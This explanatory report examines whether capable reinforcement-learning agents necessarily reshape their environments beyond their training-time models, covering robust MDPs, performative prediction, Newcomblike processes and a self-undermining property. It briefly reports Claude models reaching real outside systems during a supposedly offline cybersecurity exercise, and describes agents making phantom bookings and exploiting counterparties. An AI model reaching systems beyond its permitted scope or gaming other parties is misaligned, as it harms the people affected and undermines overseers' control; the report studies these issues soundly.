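# Do Capable AI Agents Necessarily Change Their Environments Beyond What Their Training Models Cover?

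## What is a training-time model, and how can an agent's own actions make it wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Engineers use it for robots, recommender systems and the later stages of training language models. They usually train the agent on a stand-in for the environment where it will work, such as a simulator, a log of past interactions or a set of mathematical assumptions. Whatever they prove or measure about the agent's safety applies to that stand-in. The training-time model is the description of the environment, or the set of possible descriptions, that they used to train and test the agent.

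A training-time model can be inaccurate from the start, which engineers have worried about for decades. It can also be accurate at first and become inaccurate because the agent is deployed. For example, customers work out how a negotiating program bargains, and pedestrians learn that a self-driving car will always brake for them. If changes like these must follow whenever a capable agent works among people, then safety guarantees proved before deployment hold only for a limited time, and it is important to know what determines how long.

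### The Markov decision process

Nearly all the formal work on this question starts from the Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, transition probabilities and rewards. For a sales agent, the state might be the current customer and the offers made so far, and an action is the next offer. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, such as the chance that this customer accepts this offer. The reward is the profit on that step.

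A policy, written π, is a rule that takes what the agent has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The usual measure for comparing policies is the expected discounted return R(π, P). This is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

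P takes a state and an action as inputs, but not the policy. P therefore gives the same chance that a given customer accepts a given offer whether the agent makes that offer once or to every customer in the country, every day, for a year. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) single out this assumption as the one that deployment breaks.

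### Guarantees over a set of environments

Nobody knows P exactly. An engineer with a finite log can estimate it, but a policy that is best for the estimate may do badly under transition probabilities only slightly different. The robust approach replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set, the collection of environments that the engineer considers plausible. Grand-Clément's simplest version contains every P whose entries all lie within some distance ε of the estimate, with a larger ε for transitions that the log contains less often. The engineer then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

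maximise over π the minimum, over all P in the set, of R(π, P).

If the best achievable worst-case return is 7, the chosen policy gets a return of at least 7 in every environment in the set. This robustness guarantee applies only if the true environment is in the set. If the true environment is just outside it, the return could fall below 7, but only slightly, because the return varies continuously with the transition probabilities. The objective does not limit the loss in environments further outside the set.

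A second condition is easier to miss. Grand-Clément describes the minimum as the choice of an adversary who picks one P before play begins and cannot change it afterwards. An example in the notes shows how much a policy can gain from this. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. Play then returns to the start. The uncertainty set holds two worlds, which differ only in which action leads to the good state. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than toss a coin every time, for a worst-case return of about 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin only the first time, observes which state follows, and from then on takes the action that leads to the good state has a return of about 4.29 in either world.

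If the world instead switches from one member of the set to the other just after that first observation, the policy that learned goes to the bad state forever and earns 0.45, while the coin-tossing policy still earns 2.37. The transition probabilities were in the set at every moment, but the learning policy's reward still fell below the floor of 4.29. In the basic model, "the environment lies in the set" means that one member of the set describes the environment from beginning to end. Robust models with time-varying transitions also exist, and Grand-Clément treats them separately.

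Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot experiment, calls for similar caution. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name its main difficulties as limited coverage and a mismatch between the logged behaviour and the policy to be learned. The usual remedy is pessimism, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain with a row of slot machines. In an invented example with payoffs between 0 and 1, the log has 4 plays of one machine, averaging 0.9, and 1,000 plays of another, averaging 0.7. A naive learner picks the first. A pessimistic learner computes a confidence interval for each, finds that the lower ends are roughly 0.2 and 0.66, and picks the second. Its loss compared with the best machine is then at most the amount by which it underestimated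 that machine. For full decision processes, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same idea as subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action in each state, with a larger penalty for more uncertain estimates. These results also depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the things the learner can represent. Jiang and Xie require it of the value function, and *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) requires it of the transition model. The penalty reflects how sparse the logged data are, but the log cannot contain people's reactions to a policy that nobody has yet deployed.

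### How the world comes to lie outside the set

Sometimes an agent's model of its environment is wrong from the start. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models were told that a cybersecurity exercise had no internet access, but got into real outside systems through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. The description was already false when the exercise began, so no one's reaction made it false.

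In other cases the description was once accurate but became wrong through outside drift, which is change that would have happened without the agent. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls this passive non-stationarity and gives the example of healthcare infrastructure that changes over the decades in which a hospital collects its data. Weather is another example. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) points out that the wind around a drone does not depend on the drone's control policy, and uses this to argue that planning only for an adversary can be too conservative.

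The remaining possibility is that the agent itself changed the environment. Chandak and colleagues call this active non-stationarity, and here it is called a self-caused shift. Their example is a robot that does a daily job by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and slightly lowers the next day's returns from both gaits. If each day of running lowers them by 1 percent, then after 23 days a run earns about 7.9, less than a walk earned at the start, and a walk earns about 6.3. A learner that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep running, because running still beats walking on any given day. It will make the decline worse even though it tracks it accurately. A self-caused shift can be distinguished from an external one by asking whether the change would have happened if the agent had not acted.

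A safety measure can itself cause the shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a vehicle or robot moving among other agents. Engineers record how those agents behave around an ordinary controller, then use the recordings to calculate how much extra distance the controller must keep to be safe with a chosen probability. The calculation is correct for the recorded behaviour, but the other agents react to the controller. Once it keeps the extra distance, they move differently and the recordings no longer describe them.

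Drift and self-caused shift usually occur together. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this mixed case as the most representative of many real applications, and also as the less studied. The mixture makes self-caused shift harder to measure, because a fall in performance after deployment is evidence of the agent's influence only once the effect of drift has been subtracted.

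### What an action can change

The claim that an agent "changes its environment" is ambiguous, and on one reading it is trivially true, because any action that has an effect changes the current state. A chess program that takes its opponent's queen changes the board but not the rules. Transition probabilities are meant to describe this kind of change, so it puts no guarantee at risk.

An action can also carry the agent into states that the log hardly covers. Estimates for those states are poor, so the agent may fail badly even though the environment works as it did before. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) class this as a problem of data coverage in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the probability of one step of interaction into five factors: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen action is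 carried out, the transition and the reward. By their definition, a shift occurs only if the mechanism behind at least one factor changes, so a new policy that merely visits new states changes the data without causing a shift.

This report is mainly about cases where deployment changes the transition rule itself, so that the same action in the same state now has different odds of leading to each next state. Trivedi and colleagues define "endogenous non-stationarity" similarly, as a change in transitions or rewards that deployment causes through the adaptations of other agents. Worn-out motors would not fit that definition, though they count as self-caused shift here. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) write the transition rule as P_π to show that it depends on the policy π.

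In practice, it is hard to tell a sparse log from a changed rule, because in both cases the agent does worse than its tests predicted. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source of shift from interaction data to future work.

Whether an action changes the state or the rule also depends on how much the modeller put into the state. If the robot's state includes motor wear, running no longer changes any rule. It moves the robot from "motors at 100 percent" to "motors at 99 percent" under a larger rule that stays fixed. Chandak and colleagues concede that the whole changing sequence of environments could be folded into a single "mega" process, but they object on practical grounds. Standard methods for learning from one unbroken run assume that the agent can always return to any state, and nobody can return to the public health of twenty years ago. They instead make a weaker assumption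 than a fixed environment, which is that the environment changes but the way it changes is fixed. A self-caused shift is therefore always relative to some training-time model. Whether capable agents must change their environments beyond what their models cover depends partly on how much of other people's behaviour a model can include.

### An illustration with one number

In a simple invented example, an agent makes one offer per step and earns 1 when the counterparty accepts. In the log, counterparties accept with probability 0.75, and the engineers, allowing for error, take 0.70 to 0.80 as their uncertainty set. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, making offers is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7 in the worst case. The agent could instead take a standing deal that pays a certain 0.65 per step, but that is worth only 6.5, so the robust choice is to make offers.

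Now suppose that as the agent and its copies handle more of the market, counterparties compare notes and hold out for better terms. Let m be the agent's reach, the share of all relevant interactions that it and its copies handle, and let the acceptance probability be 0.75 − 0.4m.

| Reach m | Acceptance probability | Return from offers | Inside the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.746 | 7.46 | yes |
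| 0.125 | 0.70 | 7.0 | on the edge |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 6.5 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.5 | no |

Once m exceeds 0.125, the world is outside the set and the guarantee no longer holds. Making offers, as the robust calculation recommended, is still the better choice until m reaches 0.25. Beyond that it is the wrong choice, and at half the market the agent earns 5.5, less than the minimum of 7 proven for worlds in the set.

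A pilot would probably not have revealed the problem. At 1 percent of the market, the acceptance rate falls by only 0.004, and distinguishing that from sampling noise at two standard errors takes nearly 50,000 offers. The agent's own records would also look the same if a recession had pushed acceptance down to 0.55. Only withdrawing the agent would separate the two causes. In the example, acceptance climbs back to 0.75 as m returns to zero, but withdrawal would not reverse a drop caused by a recession.

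The exit point is the half-width of the set, 0.05, divided by the response strength, which is 0.4 in this example. Response strength is how far the environment moves for a given change in what the engineers deploy.

### The claim in four parts

Trivedi and colleagues argue that an optimiser which exploits past regularities gives others a reason to adapt, and that their adaptation then destroys the regularities. They call this property self-undermining, and they expect it to strengthen with capability: for weak systems the gap between tested and deployed performance may stay within bounds, while for stronger ones the adaptations arrive as sharper breaks. From there it is a short step to a sweeping conclusion about safety guarantees. That conclusion runs together four claims which can be true or false separately:

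1. Reshaping is necessary. Any capable agent, once deployed, changes the transition rule beyond what its training-time model covers.
2. Reshaping grows with capability, that is, with how well the agent achieves its goals.
3. Reshaping grows with reach.
4. Robustness guarantees therefore lapse first where the stakes are highest.

Trivedi and colleagues stop short of claiming that capable agents necessarily change their environments beyond what their training models cover. They expect methods that assume a fixed world to keep working in narrow domains. Their argument concerns settings where people, institutions and other algorithms can respond to what the agent does.

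The acceptance-rate example assumes the claim about reach and has no term for capability, which could raise or lower the 0.4. An agent that is better at extracting concessions gives its counterparties more reason to hold out, which would raise the 0.4, while one that is better at foreseeing their reaction might moderate its offers and so lower it. "Capability" covers both skills, so the claim about capability cannot be settled without separating them.

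The claim about guarantees requires more assumptions than the other three claims. The stakes must rise with reach or capability, which seems likely enough, and engineers must not widen their uncertainty sets to match. In the example, doubling the response strength to 0.8 halves the exit point to 0.0625, and doubling the half-width of the set to 0.10 restores it to 0.125. But the wider set also lowers the floor from 7 to 6.5, the same as the standing deal yields.

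## Is such reshaping necessary, or only common?

A single capable agent whose deployment leaves the world inside its training-time model would refute the claim that reshaping is necessary. The fact that every action changes something does not establish the claim, because many actions change only the state, as capturing a queen does in chess, and an uncertainty set allows for small changes to the rule. In the offers example, the guarantee holds until the agent has an eighth of the market. An argument that the guarantee must lapse has to show why the agent's effect would exceed the margin.

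### Writing the reaction into the model

A more serious objection is that a larger model can include any reaction, just as the running robot's state can include motor wear. If counterparties bargain harder after seeing the agent's offers, the modeller can add those offers to the state, and the reaction is then an ordinary transition.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for an agent that is itself part of the world. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so an agent can be one such pattern. If the surroundings affect the agent only through its inputs, then the agent faces a partially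 observable Markov decision process, which has a fixed transition rule and a state the agent sees only in part. Other patterns can model the agent and respond to it, and the transition rule stays fixed however complex their responses are.

Some possible model therefore still covers the world after an agent has influenced it. But the fixed process in this proof has infinitely many states, while the agent has a finite memory. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that some input-output behaviour is always beyond such an agent. The claim that reshaping is necessary therefore has to be about models that an agent or its engineers can represent and estimate from the data they have.

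Including reactions in the state quickly increases the amount of data a model needs. Suppose a counterparty sees 20 offers, each at one of 10 prices, and its reaction may depend on the whole sequence. There are 10^20 possible sequences, so a log of a billion covers at most one in a hundred billion. If the reaction depends only on the number of offers seen and their total, fewer than 2,000 states are enough. Including reactions is therefore practical when the engineers already know what people react to.

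Learning theory gives a rough idea of how much experience an agent needs when it doesn't know its environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that learns by acting in an environment that may be adversarial. Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best value it could have guaranteed. Over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, the paper's bound on regret grows as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound per episode is H√(S³A/T), which is uninformative until T is larger than S³A. With 10 actions, that threshold is ten billion episodes for 1,000 states and 10^61 episodes for 10^20 states. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so better methods may need fewer episodes, but no plausible improvement would make the second number practical.

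### What an agent loses without realizability

Realizability matters most clearly for Bayesian agents. Such an agent gives each environment it can represent a prior probability and revises these probabilities as it makes observations. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that if the true environment is not among these candidates, the agent's predictions still cannot be much worse than those of its best candidate. If that candidate had a prior probability of 1/8, the agent's total logarithmic score falls short of the candidate's by at most 3 bits, however long the agent runs. But the agent loses most other guarantees. Its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its picture of causes may be wrong, and its beliefs may never settle.

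The last of these failures can occur with only two hypotheses. Suppose an agent believes that counterparties accept either 25 percent or 75 percent of offers, when the true rate is 50 percent. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of 75 percent by 3, and each refusal divides them by 3. Once there have been five more acceptances than refusals, the agent favours 75 percent at odds of 243 to 1. But because acceptances and refusals are equally likely, refusals will eventually take the lead and make the agent nearly certain of 25 percent. It will keep switching between the two wrong beliefs forever.

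Appel and Kosoy consider realizability unrealistic for agents that act in the physical world, because an exact Markov description of that world would need an astronomically large state space and the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) conclude the same about open-ended deployment, because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex as the agent.

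However, a model can be true without being exact. Appel and Kosoy let a model assign to each action a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Which distribution in the set applies can change at every step and can depend on everything the agent has done. In one of their examples, a household robot's model has fixed probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave, since people may react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict. The model is true as long as people's behavior stays within that set. Aryal and colleagues implement infra-Bayesian decision rules, which build on models of this kind.

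The strict claim is false, because a model can be coarse enough to cover every change an agent could make. In the offers example, acceptance never falls below 0.35 even if the agent takes the whole market, so a set from 0.35 to 0.80 covers every possible reach. Offers are worth only 3.5 in the worst case, so the robust agent takes the standing deal and is guaranteed 6.5, provided that the deal itself does not react. In the extreme case, a model that allows anything to happen covers every agent's effects but guarantees nothing. The claim is therefore worth debating only for models narrow enough to support a useful guarantee.

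### Agents that model each other

Game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth" when the unknown part of the environment is another player. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) recall in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that play in an infinitely repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each agent gives positive prior probability to the policies the others actually follow and acts optimally on its beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone.

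The condition is hard to meet because it is circular. Agent A's hypotheses must include B's policy, which B computes from hypotheses that must include A's policy. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither computation ends. Adding more hypotheses does not obviously help. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent, considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world containing a second AIXI.

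Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that some classes of agents can escape this circle. They construct a class of policies that contains all the computable ones and also the best responses to beliefs about that class. If no such class could exist, the claim about necessity would have a proof, at least for worlds with two or more sophisticated agents. Their construction relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. Where a definite answer would produce a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to any computable game, even one whose rules the players do not know. The strategies there are limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually stops changing,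 though it may never be able to detect that the guesses have stopped. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device to show that agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's can form consistent predictions of one another.

It is therefore logically possible for capable agents to include one another in their models. The obstacle is computational, since Demski and Garrabrant note that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. These constructions refute the strict claim, but they offer engineers little reassurance because no deployed system is close to having that much power.

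An environment's reactions to an agent do not by themselves prevent the agent from learning. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) considers environments whose responses may depend on everything the agent has ever done. It calls an environment value-stable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite series of actions. For example, a business could meet this condition if its customers return after a bad month, but not if they leave for good. For any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy eventually achieves the best long-run average reward in whichever one the agent faces. The result still assumes that the real environment is in the collection, and it sets no limit on how long the policy may take.

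### A world that contains the agent

Demski and Garrabrant's own argument is more general. Most theories of rational action treat the agent like someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. A real agent is inside the world it acts on and smaller than it. To model the world in every detail, the agent would also have to model itself in every detail, which would take a model as big as the whole agent.

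The conclusion is right, but it has limited implications for deployment. It applies to a thermostat as much as to a superhuman planner, since neither contains an exact copy of its surroundings, and guarantees about thermostats hold up well enough. It follows that every agent's detailed model is wrong somewhere, but not that the errors come from people's reactions to the agent or are large enough to matter. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that a small agent might have a correct but compressed model, such as the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, and be unable to work out most of what follows from it.

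The engineers hold the training-time model, which can be much bigger than the agent they deploy if their data centre is large enough. But the model will still be smaller than a world that contains the data centre, the engineers and their customers.

Another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples is closer to the question. Someone has to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a road that doesn't match it. More memory or a better survey would not help the mapmaker, because the builders respond to the map.

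### When the environment responds to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* how self-driving cars can face a milder version of the mapmaker's problem. In a trial, a car might drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and careful driving probably gets better results. But if a company then deploys thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers can learn this and cut them off. The careful action is described the same way as before, but it has different consequences because the policy has changed.

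Bell and colleagues model such cases by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. They call the result a Newcomblike decision process, after a puzzle in which someone predicts the player's choice and sets the prizes accordingly. Their payoffs for a simple case also fit the car. Let p be the probability with which the policy holds its line when another driver tries to cut in. Holding the line earns 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Yielding earns 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The averages are 10p for holding and 5 + 10p for yielding, so yielding is always 5 better under any given policy. The policy as a whole earns

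p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1, where the car never yields. A trial at p = 0.5 would measure 10 for yielding and 5 for holding. Engineers who then deployed a car that always yields would expect 10 and get 5.

Further learning does not fix this. A value-based learner estimates the future reward from each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate under that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In the example, only "always yield" is ratifiable. A learner that settles on it earns 5 when it could earn 10, and has no evidence of a mistake, because under that policy yielding does earn 5 and holding would earn 0.

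A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In another example from Bell and colleagues, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always puts most of its probability on one action cannot converge to this policy. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's own probabilities, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, learners kept cycling and the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge but have not proved it.

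The modelling objection applies here as well. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough if the predictor guesses the agent's action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. Aryal and colleagues tell their agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs in advance. Their predictor reads the policy with accuracy α, and the two boxes in the puzzle hold up to 10 and exactly 1. Any increase in the probability of taking only the larger box changes the expected reward by (20α − 11) times that increase, so taking one box is better once α exceeds 0.55, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The agent chooses correctly at every accuracy they tested. Because the agent was given the larger model, the experiment shows that an agent can use such a model, but not how it would acquire one.

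How often environments respond to policies is an empirical question. Bell and colleagues consider such responses common wherever AI systems deal with people, but they expect most real situations to involve them only in part. For example, most of a car's surroundings, including the road surface, respond only to what the car does.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace a simpler form of this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people act on any forecast published with enough authority, and that their actions change the outcome and necessarily invalidate the forecast. Applied to training-time models instead of forecasts, his argument is close to the claim that reshaping is necessary.

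Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts. They showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof for a single number. Let the forecast x and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(x) be the outcome that follows when x is published. The gap R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0, because R(0) cannot be negative, and at most zero when x = 1, because R(1) cannot exceed 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero for some x, and at that x the outcome equals the forecast.

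A hypothetical traffic service forecasts how full a road will be at 8 a.m. The fuller it predicts the road will be, the more drivers stay away, so a forecast of x leads to an actual fullness of R(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x.

| Published forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | +0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

Almost every forecast defeats itself, as Morgenstern expected, but a forecast of 0.5 comes true because of how people react to it. Morgenstern's "necessarily" was therefore too strong. The fact that people will react to a forecast does not by itself imply that the model will be wrong.

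The theorem shows that such a point exists but not how to find it. The service does not know R, but it could publish each day's outcome as the next day's forecast, much as engineers do when they retrain a model on fresh data. If it starts at 0.8, its next forecasts are 0.32, 0.61 and 0.44, and they converge to 0.5. Suppose drivers react more sharply, with R(x) = 1.25 − 1.5x cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 still comes true, but a service that starts at 0.6 publishes 0.35, 0.73 and 0.16, then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

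There may also be several forecasts that would come true once published. Suppose a bank's depositors read a forecast that a share x of them will withdraw their money, and as a result a share 3x² − 2x³ do so. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all come true, but publishing the last would ruin the bank, so a forecast can be accurate after publication and still be a bad one to publish.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy may avoid the self-confirming forecast. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.3 + 0.5x after a forecast of x. The self-confirming forecast is 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the event's probability to 0.8 and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The overconfident forecast scores better because it makes the event more predictable.

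Requiring continuity also excludes some realistic cases. For example, if a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, outcomes jump at the cutoff. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

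*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. In one construction, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is correct on average. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can find randomised forecasts of this kind for any bounded outcome, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. Such forecasts may not be very useful, however. In the same construction, the randomised forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would reduce it to 0.01.

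For safety guarantees, the source of the n observations matters more than the rate. Each observation is an outcome that followed a forecast the algorithm had already issued, so the algorithm becomes accurate by using data on how people reacted. An engineer who needs a guarantee before deployment has no such data. Lucas similarly argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

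### A domain whose rules do not react

Automated theorem proving is a counterexample to strict necessity. A program can search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is the next step of the proof. Whether the checker accepts a step does not depend on how skilled the prover is, how many copies of it are running or what it usually does. A prover can therefore be more capable than any human mathematician without changing the rules that determine how each action changes the state.

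The one exception would be a prover that found a bug in the checker. The programmers would fix the bug, and a step that used to pass would then fail. But they would be changing the checker to match the rules of logic, which have no bugs to exploit.

Mathematicians can still react to what happens around the checker. If capable provers led many young mathematicians to leave the field, the guarantee that every accepted proof is valid would still hold, but an earlier forecast of how many people will be able to read, teach and extend those proofs might be wrong. Whether a model still covers the deployment can therefore depend on what the guarantee is about.

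### The necessity that survives

One form of necessity does hold. A method that builds its uncertainty set from pre-deployment logs must either give a false guarantee in some markets or forgo earnings in others, as two hypothetical markets show. In the first, counterparties accept 75 percent of offers whatever the agent's reach. In the second, acceptance falls as in the earlier example, to 0.75 − 0.4m at reach m. Before deployment m is zero, so logs from the two markets look the same, and any such method produces the same set for both. When the agent takes half of each market, acceptance stays at 0.75 in the first and drops to 0.55 in the second. If the set leaves out 0.55, the guarantee is false in the second market. If the set includes 0.55, offers are worth only 5.5 in the worst case, so the robust agent takes the standing deal for 6.5, even in the first market, where offers would have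 earned 7.5.

Engineers cannot avoid this choice by analyzing the log, because it does not record how the markets differ. Other evidence might reveal the difference, such as records of how people reacted to earlier agents, a well-tested theory of what counterparties want, or a staged release large enough to show the reaction. Where people can find out an agent's policy and gain by responding to it, engineers without such evidence must either accept a guarantee that the response can invalidate or accept the drawbacks of a wider one. This argument does not depend on capability, so engineers face the same choice with a crude agent that has half the market as with a brilliant one.

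## Does a more capable agent provoke a larger reaction?

The simplest argument for a larger reaction is economic. Once machines do a job better and more cheaply than people, requiring a person to approve each step slows the work down, so employers have a reason to let the machines act alone. The machines then meet situations they didn't encounter under tighter constraints. They also do a growing share of research and invention, which makes the world change faster. Both effects widen the gap between the world the machines face and the data engineers used to train them.

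This argument is weaker than it looks. Autonomy mostly takes an agent into states that its log hardly covers, and reaching those states need not change any rule. Invention does change rules, because a new payment system or drug alters what follows from the same action. But for any single agent, most of that change is outside drift, because others would have produced it anyway. It counts as self-caused only if we treat all AI systems as one agent, and then it depends on how many copies are running as well as how good each one is. The argument also doesn't require anyone to react to a particular agent's behaviour.

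### The self-undermining property

Trivedi and colleagues focus on the reaction. They imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. Although every system is doing well by its own objective, hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

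Their appendix defines the train-test-deploy gap as J_train(π) − J_deploy(π). J_train(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π under the historical transition rule P, and J_deploy(π) is its return under P_π, the rule that holds once others have adapted to π. The gap comes from what they call endogenous non-stationarity, the part of self-caused shift that is due to other agents' adaptations.

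The self-undermining property is a stricter condition. Suppose a policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and training moves θ a small step in the direction that raises J_train fastest. The policy is self-undermining at θ if that step lowers J_deploy, which means ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0. A policy can have a large gap without this property if training still improves its deployed return, but by less than the tests predict.

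Proposition A.4 in the same appendix says when the property holds. It has four assumptions:

1. The other actors respond to the policy in the way that is best for them.
2. Their responses change smoothly as θ changes.
3. If the others did not respond, a step that improved training performance would also improve deployed performance.
4. The others' adaptations harm the agent's deployed performance.

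The proposition concludes that the policy is self-undermining if the others respond strongly enough. The proof applies the chain rule, where π_j is the policy of another actor j:

dJ_deploy/dθ = ∂J_deploy/∂θ + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j) × (dπ_j/dθ).

The first term is the direct gain from a better policy when the other actors' behaviour doesn't change, and assumption 3 makes it positive. Each term in the sum is the effect on the agent of a change in actor j's behaviour, multiplied by how much j's behaviour changes. Assumption 4 is meant to make the sum negative. If the responses are large enough, the sum outweighs the direct gain, and deployed performance falls while training performance rises.

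An invented example illustrates the direct and indirect terms. Let a be how hard an agent exploits an old regularity, such as a habit of its counterparties in bargaining. The agent earns a in training, as it would after deployment if nobody reacted. But after deployment the counterparties resist, and their resistance r = 0.25a removes a share r of the gain. The deployed return is therefore a(1 − r), or a − 0.25a². The direct term is 1 − r. The indirect term is −a × 0.25, because each unit of resistance lowers the return by a, and each unit of exploitation adds 0.25 units of resistance.

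| Exploitation a (also the training return) | Resistance r | Direct term | Indirect term | Sum | Deployed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The deployed return peaks at 1 when a = 2 and falls to 0 at a = 4, where the tests predicted 4. The gap between predicted and deployed return is 0.25a², so it exists as soon as the agent exploits anything, but the policy becomes self-undermining only beyond a = 2.

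### What the proposition does not prove

To reach its conclusion, the proposition assumes most of what matters here, namely that reactions harm the agent and that they are large enough to outweigh the direct gain. Size alone is not enough, because a stronger response would help the agent if counterparties resisted less the more it exploited them.

Capability does not appear in the proposition. The parameter θ describes a policy, and a step along the training gradient means more optimisation against old data. The proof does not imply that the response grows as the agent gets better at achieving its goals. Trivedi and colleagues argue for that link only informally. It is plausible where the agent's gain is someone else's loss, since people who lose more have more reason to look for ways to avoid the loss.

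They also answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system would model everyone's responses and plan around them. They argue that prediction has limits, and they cite empirical evidence that language models retaliate unforgivingly in repeated social dilemmas and that reinforcement learning agents keep finding unexpected exploits in multi-agent environments as they scale. The second finding supports the claim that capability leads to exploitation, but it is little evidence that exploitation leads to a reaction. Testing that would require measuring how much the other parties changed.

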